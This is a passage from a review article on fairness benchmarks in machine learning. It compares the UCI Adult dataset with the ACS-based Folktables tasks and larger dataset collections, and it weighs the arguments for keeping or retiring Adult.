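The tasks don't fully preserve the high quality of the ACS. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022), a paper on privacy attacks, points out that Folktables ignores the survey weights. Ding and colleagues' documentation says users must account for the weights if they want the sample to represent the country. The standard tasks use the weight only to drop people whose weight is below 1, so an ordinary accuracy or selection rate describes the rows in the file, as it does with Adult.

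Folktables also treats each person separately and discards the links between members of a household. A random split can therefore put one spouse in the training set and the other in the test set. Spouses tend to resemble each other in age, education and birthplace, so the test set is a little less independent of the training set than it appears. With over a million rows, the effect on the national results is probably small, but it would be worth checking in small states.

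The tasks' largest limitation is that they cover only the United States. All 255 versions of a task share one questionnaire, one set of racial categories and one body of anti-discrimination law. A method that works in every state may still fail on data from a country where the main divisions are caste or language, and tests on ACS data can't show whether it will. Ding and colleagues call their work "entirely US-centric" and say the field still lacks datasets from other countries.

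They hoped only for more thorough experiments in fairness papers, "at the very least reducing the overreliance on UCI Adult". The five tasks can serve that aim if researchers use several of them, across several states. The income task has so far attracted the most attention, partly because it resembles Adult. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* gives it "particular weight" for that reason. Some papers use the wider set, including *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026), which evaluates its models on all five tasks.

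## Multi-dataset collections and whether the data changes which method wins

If every fairness paper switched from Adult to ACSIncome, the field would still depend on one dataset, and any quirk of that dataset would affect every comparison. Some researchers have instead built collections that let people test a method on dozens of datasets with little extra work. Experiments on many datasets can also test whether other data would have led researchers to different conclusions about which methods work, as the case for retiring Adult assumes.

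### Twenty datasets and a mortgage toolkit

Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, blame the narrow choice of datasets on practical obstacles. A researcher who wanted to try a new dataset had to find it, load it, and decide which outcome counted as favorable and which groups to compare. They wrote 20 Python functions, one per dataset, that do most of this work. Each function downloads the data (or, for five datasets, prints instructions for downloading it by hand). It returns the table with a short description of the favorable labels, the protected attributes, and the values that mark the privileged group. The functions change the data as little as possible, because preparation steps can affect fairness and are hard to undo.

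The collection is less varied than its size suggests. The 20 datasets come from 16 sources, because several are versions of one another, such as three releases of the same medical survey. Adult is the largest, and half of the datasets have fewer than 5,000 rows, which makes small disparities hard to measure. Some tasks, such as predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, are no closer to a real decision than Adult's.

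Shared tools can also spread errors. The description of German Credit defines the privileged group as three codes that the original documentation lists as male. It omits Grömping's 2019 correction, so anyone who relies on it counts some single men as women.

Hirzel and Feffer hope that future papers will use at least 20 datasets, ten times the most common number in Hort and colleagues' survey.

Cooper and colleagues were more concerned with the size of datasets than with their number. Because they had found instability between training samples, they released a toolkit for a very large source, the records of mortgage applications and outcomes that US lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Unlike Adult or the ACS tasks, HMDA data contains real decisions about applicants. The weakness of using those decisions as labels is that past rejections may have been discriminatory.

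### FairGround's 44 datasets

The largest of these collections is FairGround, which Simson and colleagues introduced in *Bias Begins with Data*. They started with 37 datasets that Fabris and colleagues had found in research on fair classification, dropped those they could not obtain or reconstruct, and added the Folktables tasks. FairGround contains 44 datasets, with between 118 and more than 3.2 million rows each. It has 136 "scenarios", each of which combines a dataset with a choice of protected attributes, so Adult with sex and Adult with race are two scenarios.

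As with the smaller collection, the number of datasets overstates the variety. FairGround includes four versions of Bank Marketing, four of German Credit, three of COMPAS and ten datasets from Folktables (a full and a small version of each of the five tasks). Grouping the versions together leaves 22 sources, three of them artificial. About 60% of the datasets come from the United States. Apart from one worldwide survey of drug use, none covers Africa, India or South America, so FairGround does little to fill the gap that Ding and colleagues acknowledged in their US-only tasks.

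FairGround's software downloads each dataset from its original source and prepares it with a default set of steps. It fills in missing numbers with the median, turns categories into yes-or-no columns, and predicts the label that an annotator marked as desirable. For methods that accept only two groups, it merges the values of the protected attribute into a majority and a minority. Users can change any of these steps, but if two papers keep the defaults, their experiments will be the same, which is often not true of two papers on Adult.

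However, a mistake in the defaults would reach every user. FairGround's version of Adult has 32,560 rows, one fewer than the donors' training file, so it evidently leaves out their test file. Its versions of the arrhythmia dataset and Communities and Crime are also each one row short. The software may be treating the first row of a file without headings as the column names. One missing row hardly matters, but a wrong label or group definition would spread in the same way.

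Other researchers have begun to use FairGround. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, ran experiments on 36 of its datasets with the default preparation. They study recourse, which is advice to rejected applicants on what to change to be accepted. Because many FairGround datasets have little to do with situations where such advice matters, they added three datasets about credit. Testing on a large collection can show that a result is general, but researchers still need some data that fits their problem.

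### How the selection algorithm works

Testing a method on all 136 scenarios takes a lot of computation, so FairGround includes an algorithm that picks a small but varied subset. The algorithm measures variety by how fairness interventions perform on the data, regardless of what the data is about.

For each scenario, Simson and colleagues recorded how much each of seven interventions changed four scores, compared with plain logistic regression. Two of the scores measure predictive performance and two measure fairness. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of scenarios. The correlation is high if the same interventions produce the largest and smallest changes in both, and negative if the order tends to reverse. The algorithm uses these correlations as follows:

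1. It starts with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others.
2. It discards the other scenarios based on the same dataset.
3. For each remaining scenario, it calculates the average correlation with the scenarios already chosen, and adds the one with the lowest average.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has a set number of scenarios, or until the lowest average is no longer below a set limit.

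Suppose the algorithm has chosen scenarios X and Y. Candidate P has a correlation of 0.3 with X and −0.5 with Y, for an average of −0.1. Candidate Q has a correlation of 0.1 with both. The algorithm adds P because P has the lower average, even though P is more correlated with X than Q is. If the limit on the average were zero, Q would not qualify at this stage.

When set to return five scenarios, the algorithm selected public health coverage by race; heart disease by sex; HMDA by sex and race together; New York police stops by sex, race and age together; and a small version of the ACS employment task by race. With a limit of zero instead of a fixed number of scenarios, it selected 22. Adult is in neither collection.

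The algorithm stops when every remaining scenario has an average correlation of zero or more with the chosen ones, so results on Adult are not, on average, negatively correlated with those on the other 22 datasets. Someone who has already tested a method on those 22 would probably learn little by adding Adult. That is a reason to leave Adult out of a large collection, but it is not evidence that Adult misleads people.

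The algorithm may also pick some datasets because their results are noisy, not because they add variety. On a small dataset, the ranking of the interventions depends partly on chance, which tends to weaken its correlation with the rankings on other datasets. The heart disease data has only 303 patients, and the algorithm picked it second in all three of FairGround's five-dataset collections. The dataset may be unusual, but its small size would tend to make it look unusual anyway.

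### Unstable rankings in 5,440 models

Simson and colleagues used the same seven interventions to test how far results depend on the dataset. Two change the data before training: LFR and the disparate impact remover, which shifts the values in each column so that the groups look alike. Four act during training, including the grid-search version of the reductions approach and adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the classifier's output. The seventh adjusts finished predictions. Adding the plain baseline makes eight methods, and training each on 136 scenarios with five random splits gives 5,440 models.

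A large share of the interventions changed a score by 0.01 or less. Where the changes were bigger, better fairness often came with worse predictions. LFR, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. LFR failed altogether in some scenarios.

On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven interventions never came first on either fairness measure. Across all 44 datasets, each of those interventions came first at least once on the measure that FairGround calls equalized odds. (The published formula for this measure compares only true positive rates, which makes it a measure of equal opportunity.) A researcher who used only the three traditional datasets might have dismissed methods that work well elsewhere.

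That inference is weak, because a method has far more chances to come first by luck on 44 datasets than on three. The three traditional datasets also produced four different winners on the same measure. Unless there were ties, the winner must have changed within a single dataset, either between random splits or between protected attributes. Some of the instability would therefore remain even if everyone used the same data. Separating the two causes would require comparing how much rankings differ between datasets with how much they differ between splits of one dataset, and the published results don't include that comparison.

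Many of the effects were also tiny, and if six interventions each change a disparity by less than a percentage point, their order means very little. Some scenarios may have had almost no disparity to remove. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* reports that on the ACS mobility and employment tasks, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of less than 1 point between white and Black people before any intervention. On ACSIncome the gap was 16 points, and it rose to 38 when the comparison covered four racial groups. FairGround's experiment reduced every protected attribute to two groups, so it probably included many scenarios in which even an excellent intervention could achieve very little.

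### Dataset properties that predict success

A dataset's measurable properties explain part of the variation. For each intervention, Simson and colleagues trained a random forest to predict its effect from properties such as the number of rows, the share of missing values and the difference in base rates. How accurately the other columns predict the protected attribute was important for predicting changes in the equalized odds measure under every intervention. Differences in base rates were important for some interventions and negligible for others. The effect of adversarial debiasing depended more on the structure of the table, such as the proportion of binary columns.

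One reason to expect different results on Adult and ACSIncome is that only Adult's relationship column reveals the sex of husbands and wives.

However, a practitioner can't use the analysis to choose an intervention. The importance scores show that a property helps predict an effect, but not in which direction. Many of the 136 scenarios also share a source, so the forests may have partly learned to identify datasets by size and shape.

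### Testing the conjecture about thresholds

Ding and colleagues conjectured that on all their census tasks, no intervention would beat a well-tuned model with a separate threshold for each group. André Cruz and Moritz Hardt tested this conjecture in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt helped invent the threshold method and co-wrote *Retiring Adult*, so he is not a neutral party, but the code and the results for every model are public.

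The 2016 paper that introduced the method gives some support to the conjecture, because its proof of optimality also covers scores that are close to the best possible. Later work constructed cases in which this fails for other ways of measuring error, but it was not known whether such cases occur in real data.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to the threshold method in two ways. Researchers usually made it equalize error rates exactly, while the other methods left some disparity and so kept more accuracy. The methods also started from different models, so another method could win because its underlying score was better.

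Their solution to the second problem is "unprocessing". It takes a classifier trained to be fair and picks new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a disparity of 15 points, and model B is 80% accurate with a disparity of 5 points. Neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 81%, A has the better underlying score. Adjusting A's thresholds until its disparity is also 5 points should therefore give an accuracy of at least 80%.

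For each of the five ACS tasks, with race as the protected attribute, the experiment went as follows:

1. They combined four types of model with five interventions, including LFR and both versions of the reductions approach. With the plain models, this gave 20 methods.
2. They trained each method 50 times with different random settings, for 1,000 models per task.
3. They unprocessed all 1,000 models and selected the most accurate, without regard to fairness.
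4. They adjusted that single model's thresholds to allow an equalized odds gap of 0 points, then 1 point, and so on up to its original gap.
5. They compared the resulting curve of accuracy against disparity with all 1,000 original models, on people whom none of the models had seen.

On every task, the curve from the one adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The result held when the study repeated the experiment with only white and Black people, and on a survey of medical spending. The study trained 11,000 models in total.

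The interventions had some benefit, since on three of the five tasks the most accurate underlying score came from a model trained with one. They may have improved accuracy partly by using more computing, since the main version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. Adjusting the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

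This is strong evidence for equalized odds on this kind of data, but the study didn't test demographic parity and covered only interventions with usable public software. It also relied on knowing each person's race at the moment of decision, which the law may forbid a lender to use. Five of the six datasets came from one survey. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of their known defects, and they used ACSIncome as the modern version of Adult, so they never tested Adult itself. The result also held on the medical survey, which is almost exactly Adult's size at 49,075 people, though with much wider margins of error.

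### Adult and the census tasks side by side

Two papers from 2026 do include both Adult and ACS data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* studies models that are pretrained on a huge number of synthetic tables and can then make predictions on a new table from labeled examples, without further training. It introduces FairTFM, in which a second component is trained to predict the protected attribute from the model's internal representation of each person. The model is trained to make that prediction fail, and a weight, λ, controls how much this goal counts during training.

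The researchers tested it on 120 ACS tasks (every combination of five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states) and on 12 tasks from six older datasets, including three from Adult. The table shows average accuracy and the average demographic parity gap for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, ACS tasks | Gap, ACS tasks | Accuracy, older tasks | Gap, older tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
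| TabPFNv2.5 (no intervention) | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 79.3% | 9.7 points |
| Boosted trees | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 78.0% | 10.0 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 78.4% | 9.9 points |
| FairPFN (an earlier fair model) | 69.0% | 4.3 points | 73.7% | 4.5 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 75.2% | 4.9 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 70.8% | 1.1 points |

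The broad pattern is the same in both halves of the table. The most accurate models have large gaps, the models trained for fairness have smaller gaps and lower accuracy, and raising λ reduces both FairTFM's gaps and its accuracy.

Compared with TabPFNv2.5, the strongest version of FairTFM loses about 8 points of accuracy on both sets of tasks, but it closes 51% of the gap on the ACS tasks and 89% on the older ones. Testing only on the older datasets would therefore greatly overstate how much the method helps on recent census data. A skewed label like Adult's could produce this difference, because a classifier can then approach parity by giving nearly everyone the same prediction, but the averages don't show which of the six datasets were responsible.

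Some comparisons between models also change between the ACS tasks and the older ones. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 is as accurate as logistic regression on the ACS tasks and has a smaller gap, but it is 3 points less accurate on the older tasks. FairPFN has the smallest gap on the ACS tasks, but FairTFM with λ = 25 and an intermediate version both have smaller gaps on the older ones.

*Where to Intervene?* compares Adult directly with the Utah version of ACSIncome, along with COMPAS and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. It mainly studies training on artificial records that contain enough random noise to hide any real person's contribution. It tests eight interventions at 12 levels of privacy, with three types of model and 20 random repetitions.

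Adjusting finished predictions gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness on both Adult and Utah, even though the two differ in survey, decade and income cut-off. The researchers scored each result by its distance from perfect accuracy and zero disparity, weighted equally. By this score, adjusting predictions beat changing the data in 73% of matched comparisons and changing the training in 79%. These figures pool all four datasets, so they don't show whether the advantage was equally large on Adult and Utah. They also somewhat overstate the advantage of adjusting predictions, because the researchers counted only the two more reliable methods in that category.

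Individual methods were less predictable. Grid search had almost no effect on the three real datasets but sometimes helped on the artificial one. LFR gave the smallest disparities of any method that changes the data, but it greatly reduced accuracy. With some settings, it failed on COMPAS because the altered data contained only one label.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

FairGround's experiment found that no method won consistently, while Cruz and Hardt found that the same method won every time. Much of this conflict comes from how they ran their comparisons.

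The two studies may not have tested the same threshold method. Simson and colleagues describe theirs as group-specific thresholds and cite the 2016 paper, but they label it "CalibratedEqOdds" in a table of results. In AIF360, the toolkit they used, that name belongs to a different method, which is also meant to keep scores meaningful as probabilities. *Where to Intervene?* tested both and found the calibrated one erratic and the original reliable. If FairGround's experiment used the calibrated method, its rankings are not evidence for or against Ding and colleagues' conjecture.

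The starting model also matters, because the theory applies to scores close to the best possible. FairGround's experiment applied the threshold method to logistic regression. In the other study, the winning scores all came from boosted trees, and no method based on logistic regression came near the best combinations of accuracy and fairness.

The studies also define winning differently. FairGround ranks methods on one score at a time, so a method that removes a disparity by making much worse predictions can come first on fairness. This may be why LFR ranks well there. LFR behaved similarly on the other two studies' datasets, where it also achieved small disparities but lost so much accuracy that it was a poor choice.

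### What carries over to other data

The averages for the ten models in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* allow a rough check of how much of a ranking holds when the data changes. Ranking the models by demographic parity gap gives a correlation of 0.81 between the ACS tasks and the older ones. Most of that agreement arises because the four models trained for fairness have smaller gaps than the six ordinary models on both sets of tasks. Among the six ordinary models, the correlation is only 0.26. On the older tasks, five of those six have gaps within half a point of one another, so their order is close to random.

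Accuracy rankings are steadier, with a correlation of 0.92 for all ten models. This fits the earlier experiment on versions of the Bank Marketing data, where rankings by predictive performance were fairly stable and rankings by equalized odds were not.

Testing a strong intervention on Adult can therefore probably show whether it reduces a disparity and whether it lowers accuracy, but not how large either effect will be on other data. A narrow win over a similar method on Adult is weak evidence that the method will win elsewhere. Even this may overstate what Adult results can show, since an average over 12 tasks is steadier than a result on one dataset.

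The conclusion about thresholds has held across more changes of data than any other finding here, but none of these studies runs the decisive test for Adult, which is to apply the unprocessing procedure to Adult and ACSIncome side by side. The Adult part would take little computing time, since the medical survey, which is about the same size, took 31 hours of processor time.

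## Arguments for keeping Adult and what retiring it would involve

Researchers have published fairness results on Adult since 2009, and they have reasons beyond habit to keep using it. One is that a dispute about a method is easier to settle when both sides test it on the same data.

### Comparing new methods with old ones

In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) compare ways of estimating how uncertain a classifier is about each person. They call the ACS data "the improved version of Adult" but also include Adult "for parity with prior work".

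Among other methods, Rosenblatt and Witter tested Cooper and colleagues' ensemble, which declines to predict when its models disagree too much. They found that abstaining lowered the error rate but had an unpredictable effect on demographic parity. This finding conflicts with Cooper and colleagues' more hopeful conclusion. If Rosenblatt and Witter had tested the ensemble only on unfamiliar data, its defenders could have blamed the data.

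But the two papers used Adult differently. Rosenblatt and Witter used 45,222 rows and boosted trees, while Cooper and colleagues used 30,162 rows and other types of model. Rosenblatt and Witter also ran the older method themselves instead of copying its published scores, and anyone who can do that can run both methods on any dataset. Published scores are a poor substitute because papers on Adult differ in the rows, columns and groups they use. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with the Iris flower dataset. Several versions with different measurements circulated for years, so the accuracies in many papers may not be comparable.

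The old data is harder to avoid when a paper claims to improve on a specific earlier result. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) extends a method originally presented on COMPAS. It accepts the criticism of that dataset and reports the COMPAS results only as a technical comparison, with a warning that the data contains no reliable ground truth. Papers could use Adult in the same limited way.

### A cheap first test

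Adult's two data files take up less than 6 megabytes, so a student can train a classifier on them in seconds. Longjohn and colleagues, who write as repository curators at UC Irvine, include teaching and checking new methods among the legitimate uses of benchmarks. Adult suits both because its usual results are well known, so someone whose logistic regression is only 60% accurate on it knows that the code has a bug.

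Speed also matters during peer review. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a critique of fairness research on criminal justice data, notes that researchers sometimes add experiments during a rebuttal period of less than a week. Such a short deadline favors any free tabular dataset about people that includes demographic labels.

Image recognition offers a good precedent for using a small dataset this way. Hardt describes how researchers tried model designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and then scaled up the promising ones to the much larger ImageNet. Models ranked in largely the same order on both. A researcher could similarly develop a method on Adult and then test it properly on other data.

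The precedent supports using Adult only as a first stage, though, and many fairness papers have no larger second stage. Researchers who develop a method on Adult can also end up fitting the method's settings to the dataset's quirks. In their threshold experiment, Ding and colleagues chose LFR's settings by a search at the $50,000 cut-off, which may have made LFR look worse at the other cut-offs.

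There are also small alternatives to Adult. Rosenblatt and Witter's ACS dataset has 16,249 people, about a third as many as their version of Adult.

### Faults that researchers already know

Adult's faults are unusually well documented. Ding and colleagues traced its source and measured the effect of its income cut-off, and Fabris and colleagues wrote a detailed datasheet. A careful reader can take these faults into account, but a new dataset may have faults that nobody has found yet. The ACS employment task, for example, counts people on leave from their jobs as not employed.

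Newer data can also come with poorer descriptions. Rosenblatt and Witter describe their ACS task as predicting employment in their list of datasets, but label it ACS Income in their results. The error rate of 22% would fit either task, so it doesn't show which one they used.

However, documentation helps only the people who read it. The repository's documentation for German Credit had wrong or mixed-up codes for eight variables, according to Longjohn and colleagues. For example, the code it gave for owning a home actually meant renting one. Grömping corrected the errors, but the faulty original has remained in wide use.

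Knowing about a fault doesn't always let a reader correct for it, either. A reader may know that the $50,000 cut-off can make a fairness method's loss of accuracy look small, but can't work out from a paper's results on Adult how large the loss would be at $25,000. The researchers would have to rerun the experiment to find out.

The argument for keeping Adult because its faults are well understood also counts against every replacement, since people find a dataset's faults by using and examining it. Adult had been public for 25 years before anyone published its exact source. If researchers wait until a newer dataset is equally well understood before using it, they will never switch.

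### Getting the ranking right

The best argument for keeping Adult is probably that a method that outperforms another on Adult usually does so on other datasets too. Most criticisms of Adult concern the size of an effect, such as how much accuracy a method loses in reaching parity. A defender can accept all of these criticisms and still claim that the ranking of methods usually holds.

Hardt argues for judging benchmarks this way in general, and considers model rankings their main scientific product because rankings carry over to new data much better than accuracies do. The most striking evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset built from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

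*The Benchmarking Epistemology* similarly concludes that claims about rankings on ImageNet are more modest than claims about error rates and have better support.

Methods can rank in the same order on Adult as on other datasets. Rosenblatt and Witter measured how much four methods' uncertainty estimates changed when they varied the depth of the trees. The order of the four methods was the same on all five of their classification datasets, including Adult and the ACS data. But the differences between methods were large, with scores on Adult ranging from 0.08 to 0.45, and the scores do not measure gaps between groups. Rankings by disparity have been much less stable across datasets.

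There is a further difficulty that ImageNet doesn't have. A fairness comparison needs to weigh accuracy against disparity, and the overall winner can change even if the order on each measure stays the same. Suppose a researcher adds the error rate to the disparity and prefers the lower total:

| | Method A | Method B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 15 + 8 = 23 | 17 + 5 = 22 | B |
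| Second dataset, with half the disparity | 15 + 4 = 19 | 17 + 2.5 = 19.5 | A |

On both invented datasets, method A is more accurate and method B has the smaller disparity, but the preferred method changes because the disparities shrink from one dataset to the other. Effect size therefore matters even to someone who only wants a ranking. Hardt reports a related problem in benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding weak models can change the order of the best ones.

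### Domain knowledge or simulated data

Other critics think that replacing Adult with ACSIncome would change too little. Their argument comes from work on COMPAS and similar datasets by Bao and colleagues, who object to using real people's records as a generic test of algorithms.

They argue that researchers writing a typical methods paper treat the data as secondary and concentrate on beating other methods. Those who don't know the domain then make basic mistakes. Some have treated a prediction of high risk as the outcome a defendant would prefer, simply because the dataset codes high risk as "positive". Others count being granted bail as a good outcome, although many defendants can't afford to pay it and stay in jail.

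Bao and colleagues advise researchers to study criminal justice data with people who know the courts, and to avoid using it as a generic example. Fabris and colleagues repeat this advice for COMPAS. But building the relationships needed to get criminal justice data can take years, and even an application for existing data may take months.

Bao and colleagues want reviewers to encourage "well-designed simulations" instead of COMPAS when researchers use it only because they think reviewers expect real data. The advantage is that the researcher knows the correct labels in a simulation. Suppose a researcher invents 300 high earners in group b and deliberately mislabels 60 of them as low earners. A classifier finds 180 of the other 240, or 75%. This equals its rate in group a, where all the labels are right, so it satisfies equal opportunity by the recorded labels. But if it finds only 24 of the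 60 mislabeled people, its true rate in group b is 204 out of 300, or 68%, a 7-point gap that nobody could have seen on real data.

Researchers can design a simulation in which their own method does well, a weakness that real data was supposed to avoid. Success in simulation also may not carry over to real data, as happened with grid search in *Where to Intervene?*. Simulation seems best for checking whether a method works as it should in theory under known conditions, including conditions designed to make it fail.

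Ding and colleagues answer the objection by distinguishing two uses of census data. Social scientists use it to study inequality in areas such as income and housing, while Ding and colleagues use it to study algorithms, for example to compare methods or test whether they still work in another state. They cite Bao and colleagues to support this distinction.

The two papers agree less than that citation suggests. Bao and colleagues also distinguish methods papers from substantive research, but they direct their criticism at methods papers, and Ding and colleagues built Folktables for methods papers. However, much of this criticism depends on facts about criminal justice, such as the unreliability of arrest records and the risk that a careless result about defendants will enter a political debate. Census survey data on income have milder versions of these problems.

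The distinction therefore works for technical claims, such as that a program keeps a disparity within its set limit, but not for the claim that the program would make lending fairer. That claim requires a label about lending and a judgment about which mistakes hurt applicants most, and neither Adult nor ACSIncome can provide them.

### Current notices about Adult

In June 2026, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page on Adult still listed the source only as the "1994 Census database" and mentioned neither the criticism nor any newer dataset. On a redesigned version of the page, the field for an introductory paper is blank. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories use this field to give background on how a dataset came about.

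Fairlearn's user guide, under the heading *Adult Census Dataset*, presents Ding and colleagues' datasets and explains that they are meant to replace Adult. Fairlearn's page on ACSIncome calls the dataset an "improved alternative" and mentions the problem with the fixed cut-off. But the package still includes `fetch_adult`, a function that loads Adult, and the function's description does not open with a deprecation notice.

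AIF360 also has a function called `fetch_adult`, which comes with no caution about the data. By default, it merges everyone who isn't white into one protected group and drops incomplete rows, leaving 45,222. Choosing numerical columns only changes which people are in the experiment, because it removes the columns with missing values and so keeps all 48,842 rows.

The frankest notice is in mlr3fairness, a toolkit for the programming language R. Its page *Adult Dataset* has a section on known problems, which cites Ding and colleagues and warns that Adult can support only very limited conclusions about the real world. The developers kept the dataset because it is a widely used benchmark and "can still serve this purpose". (The page also gives the training file 30,178 rows. The stated filters should leave 30,718, so two digits have probably changed places.)

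### The Boston housing precedent

scikit-learn, a popular Python package for machine learning, has already removed a famous dataset. The Boston housing data describes 506 areas around the city with 13 attributes, and the usual task is to predict house prices. The dataset's creators calculated one of the attributes from the share of Black residents, on the assumption that racial segregation raised prices. The calculation isn't reversible, so users can't recover the original share.

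Reina (2017) called the attribute racist in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset* and asked the developers to switch to newer housing data from Ames, Iowa. A reply pointed out that researchers need data on ethnicity to check whether automated decisions are fair, but conceded that this was arguably not what the Boston data was for.

More than three years later, the developers were still discussing what to do. Grisel (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, warned that removing the dataset would break examples in books and tutorials that are slow to update. Jalali (2020) replied that if the developers kept the dataset and added a warning, most people would ignore the warning and leave their code alone, and that if they removed it and supplied replacement code to copy and paste, people would use that code, although some would still download the Boston data from elsewhere.

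The scikit-learn developers removed the Boston housing dataset in two steps, deprecating its loading function in version 1.0 and deleting it in version 1.2. The notice in *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* gives the reasons and the code for two alternatives, along with code for fetching the original for people who want to study or teach ethics. Fairlearn has kept the dataset as a case study in *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*.

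The case for removing Adult is in some ways weaker than the case for removing the Boston housing data. Boston contains a column built on an objectionable assumption, while the main complaint about Adult is that it gives misleading results. Some researchers also need Adult itself to check an earlier claim, whereas a lesson on predicting house prices works as well with the Ames data as with Boston. The Boston precedent best fits the example notebooks in fairness toolkits, because most of their readers are learning and have no earlier result to match.

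### Ways to retire Adult

Despite the title of their paper, "Retiring Adult," Ding and colleagues asked only for less reliance on the dataset. Deleting it would be nearly impossible anyway, because its license lets anyone share copies and AIF360 downloads it from OpenML, a separate repository. Retiring it would realistically mean changing how people find and use it.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes several levels of deprecation. The mildest is an update that keeps the valid parts of a benchmark and fixes the rest. For Adult, that could mean switching to IPUMS Adult and reporting results at several income cut-offs. Including $50,000 would keep much of the connection to older work, though the data would still be from 1994.

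The same proposal would let outsiders such as government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups deprecate a benchmark that its developers have abandoned. That may not be necessary for Adult, since UCI's page still lists contact details for Kohavi.

Adding a notice to UCI's page would take almost no work. It could name the true source, explain the problem with the cut-off, and link to IPUMS Adult and Folktables. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) argues that repositories can help prevent misuse, including the mistake of overlooking strong baselines. UCI's page already has a section for baseline results, which could include the result of always predicting a low income. However, if Jalali is right about warnings, a notice alone would change few people's habits.

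Changing the toolkits' examples would probably do more, since those examples helped make Adult a default. AIF360's notebook for LFR, for instance, could load ACSIncome instead of Adult. Newcomers would then start with the newer data, and anyone who needed Adult could still load it.

New examples won't persuade authors who fear that reviewers will reject a paper without comparisons to established benchmarks. Bao and colleagues call leaving out a commonly used dataset "a dangerous gamble" for this reason. Conferences could tell reviewers not to demand results on Adult when a paper has suitable data of its own.

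*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarizes a stricter proposal, under which whoever deprecates a dataset should give reasons, a timeline, a plan for limiting any harm, a way to appeal and rules for later access. Researchers would then have to confirm in future papers that they hadn't used a deprecated version. For Adult, such a ban would rule out legitimate replications. Asking researchers whether any of their conclusions rest on Adult alone would be more useful.

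Using Adult only alongside newer datasets would meet that standard if researchers report the results for each dataset separately. Rosenblatt and Witter, for example, tested classifiers that can abstain, and checked whether the people who received predictions resembled the full population. The differences were small on most datasets, but on Adult, one method produced a noticeably different mix of people. Researchers who used only Adult could have mistaken that exception for a general property of the method.
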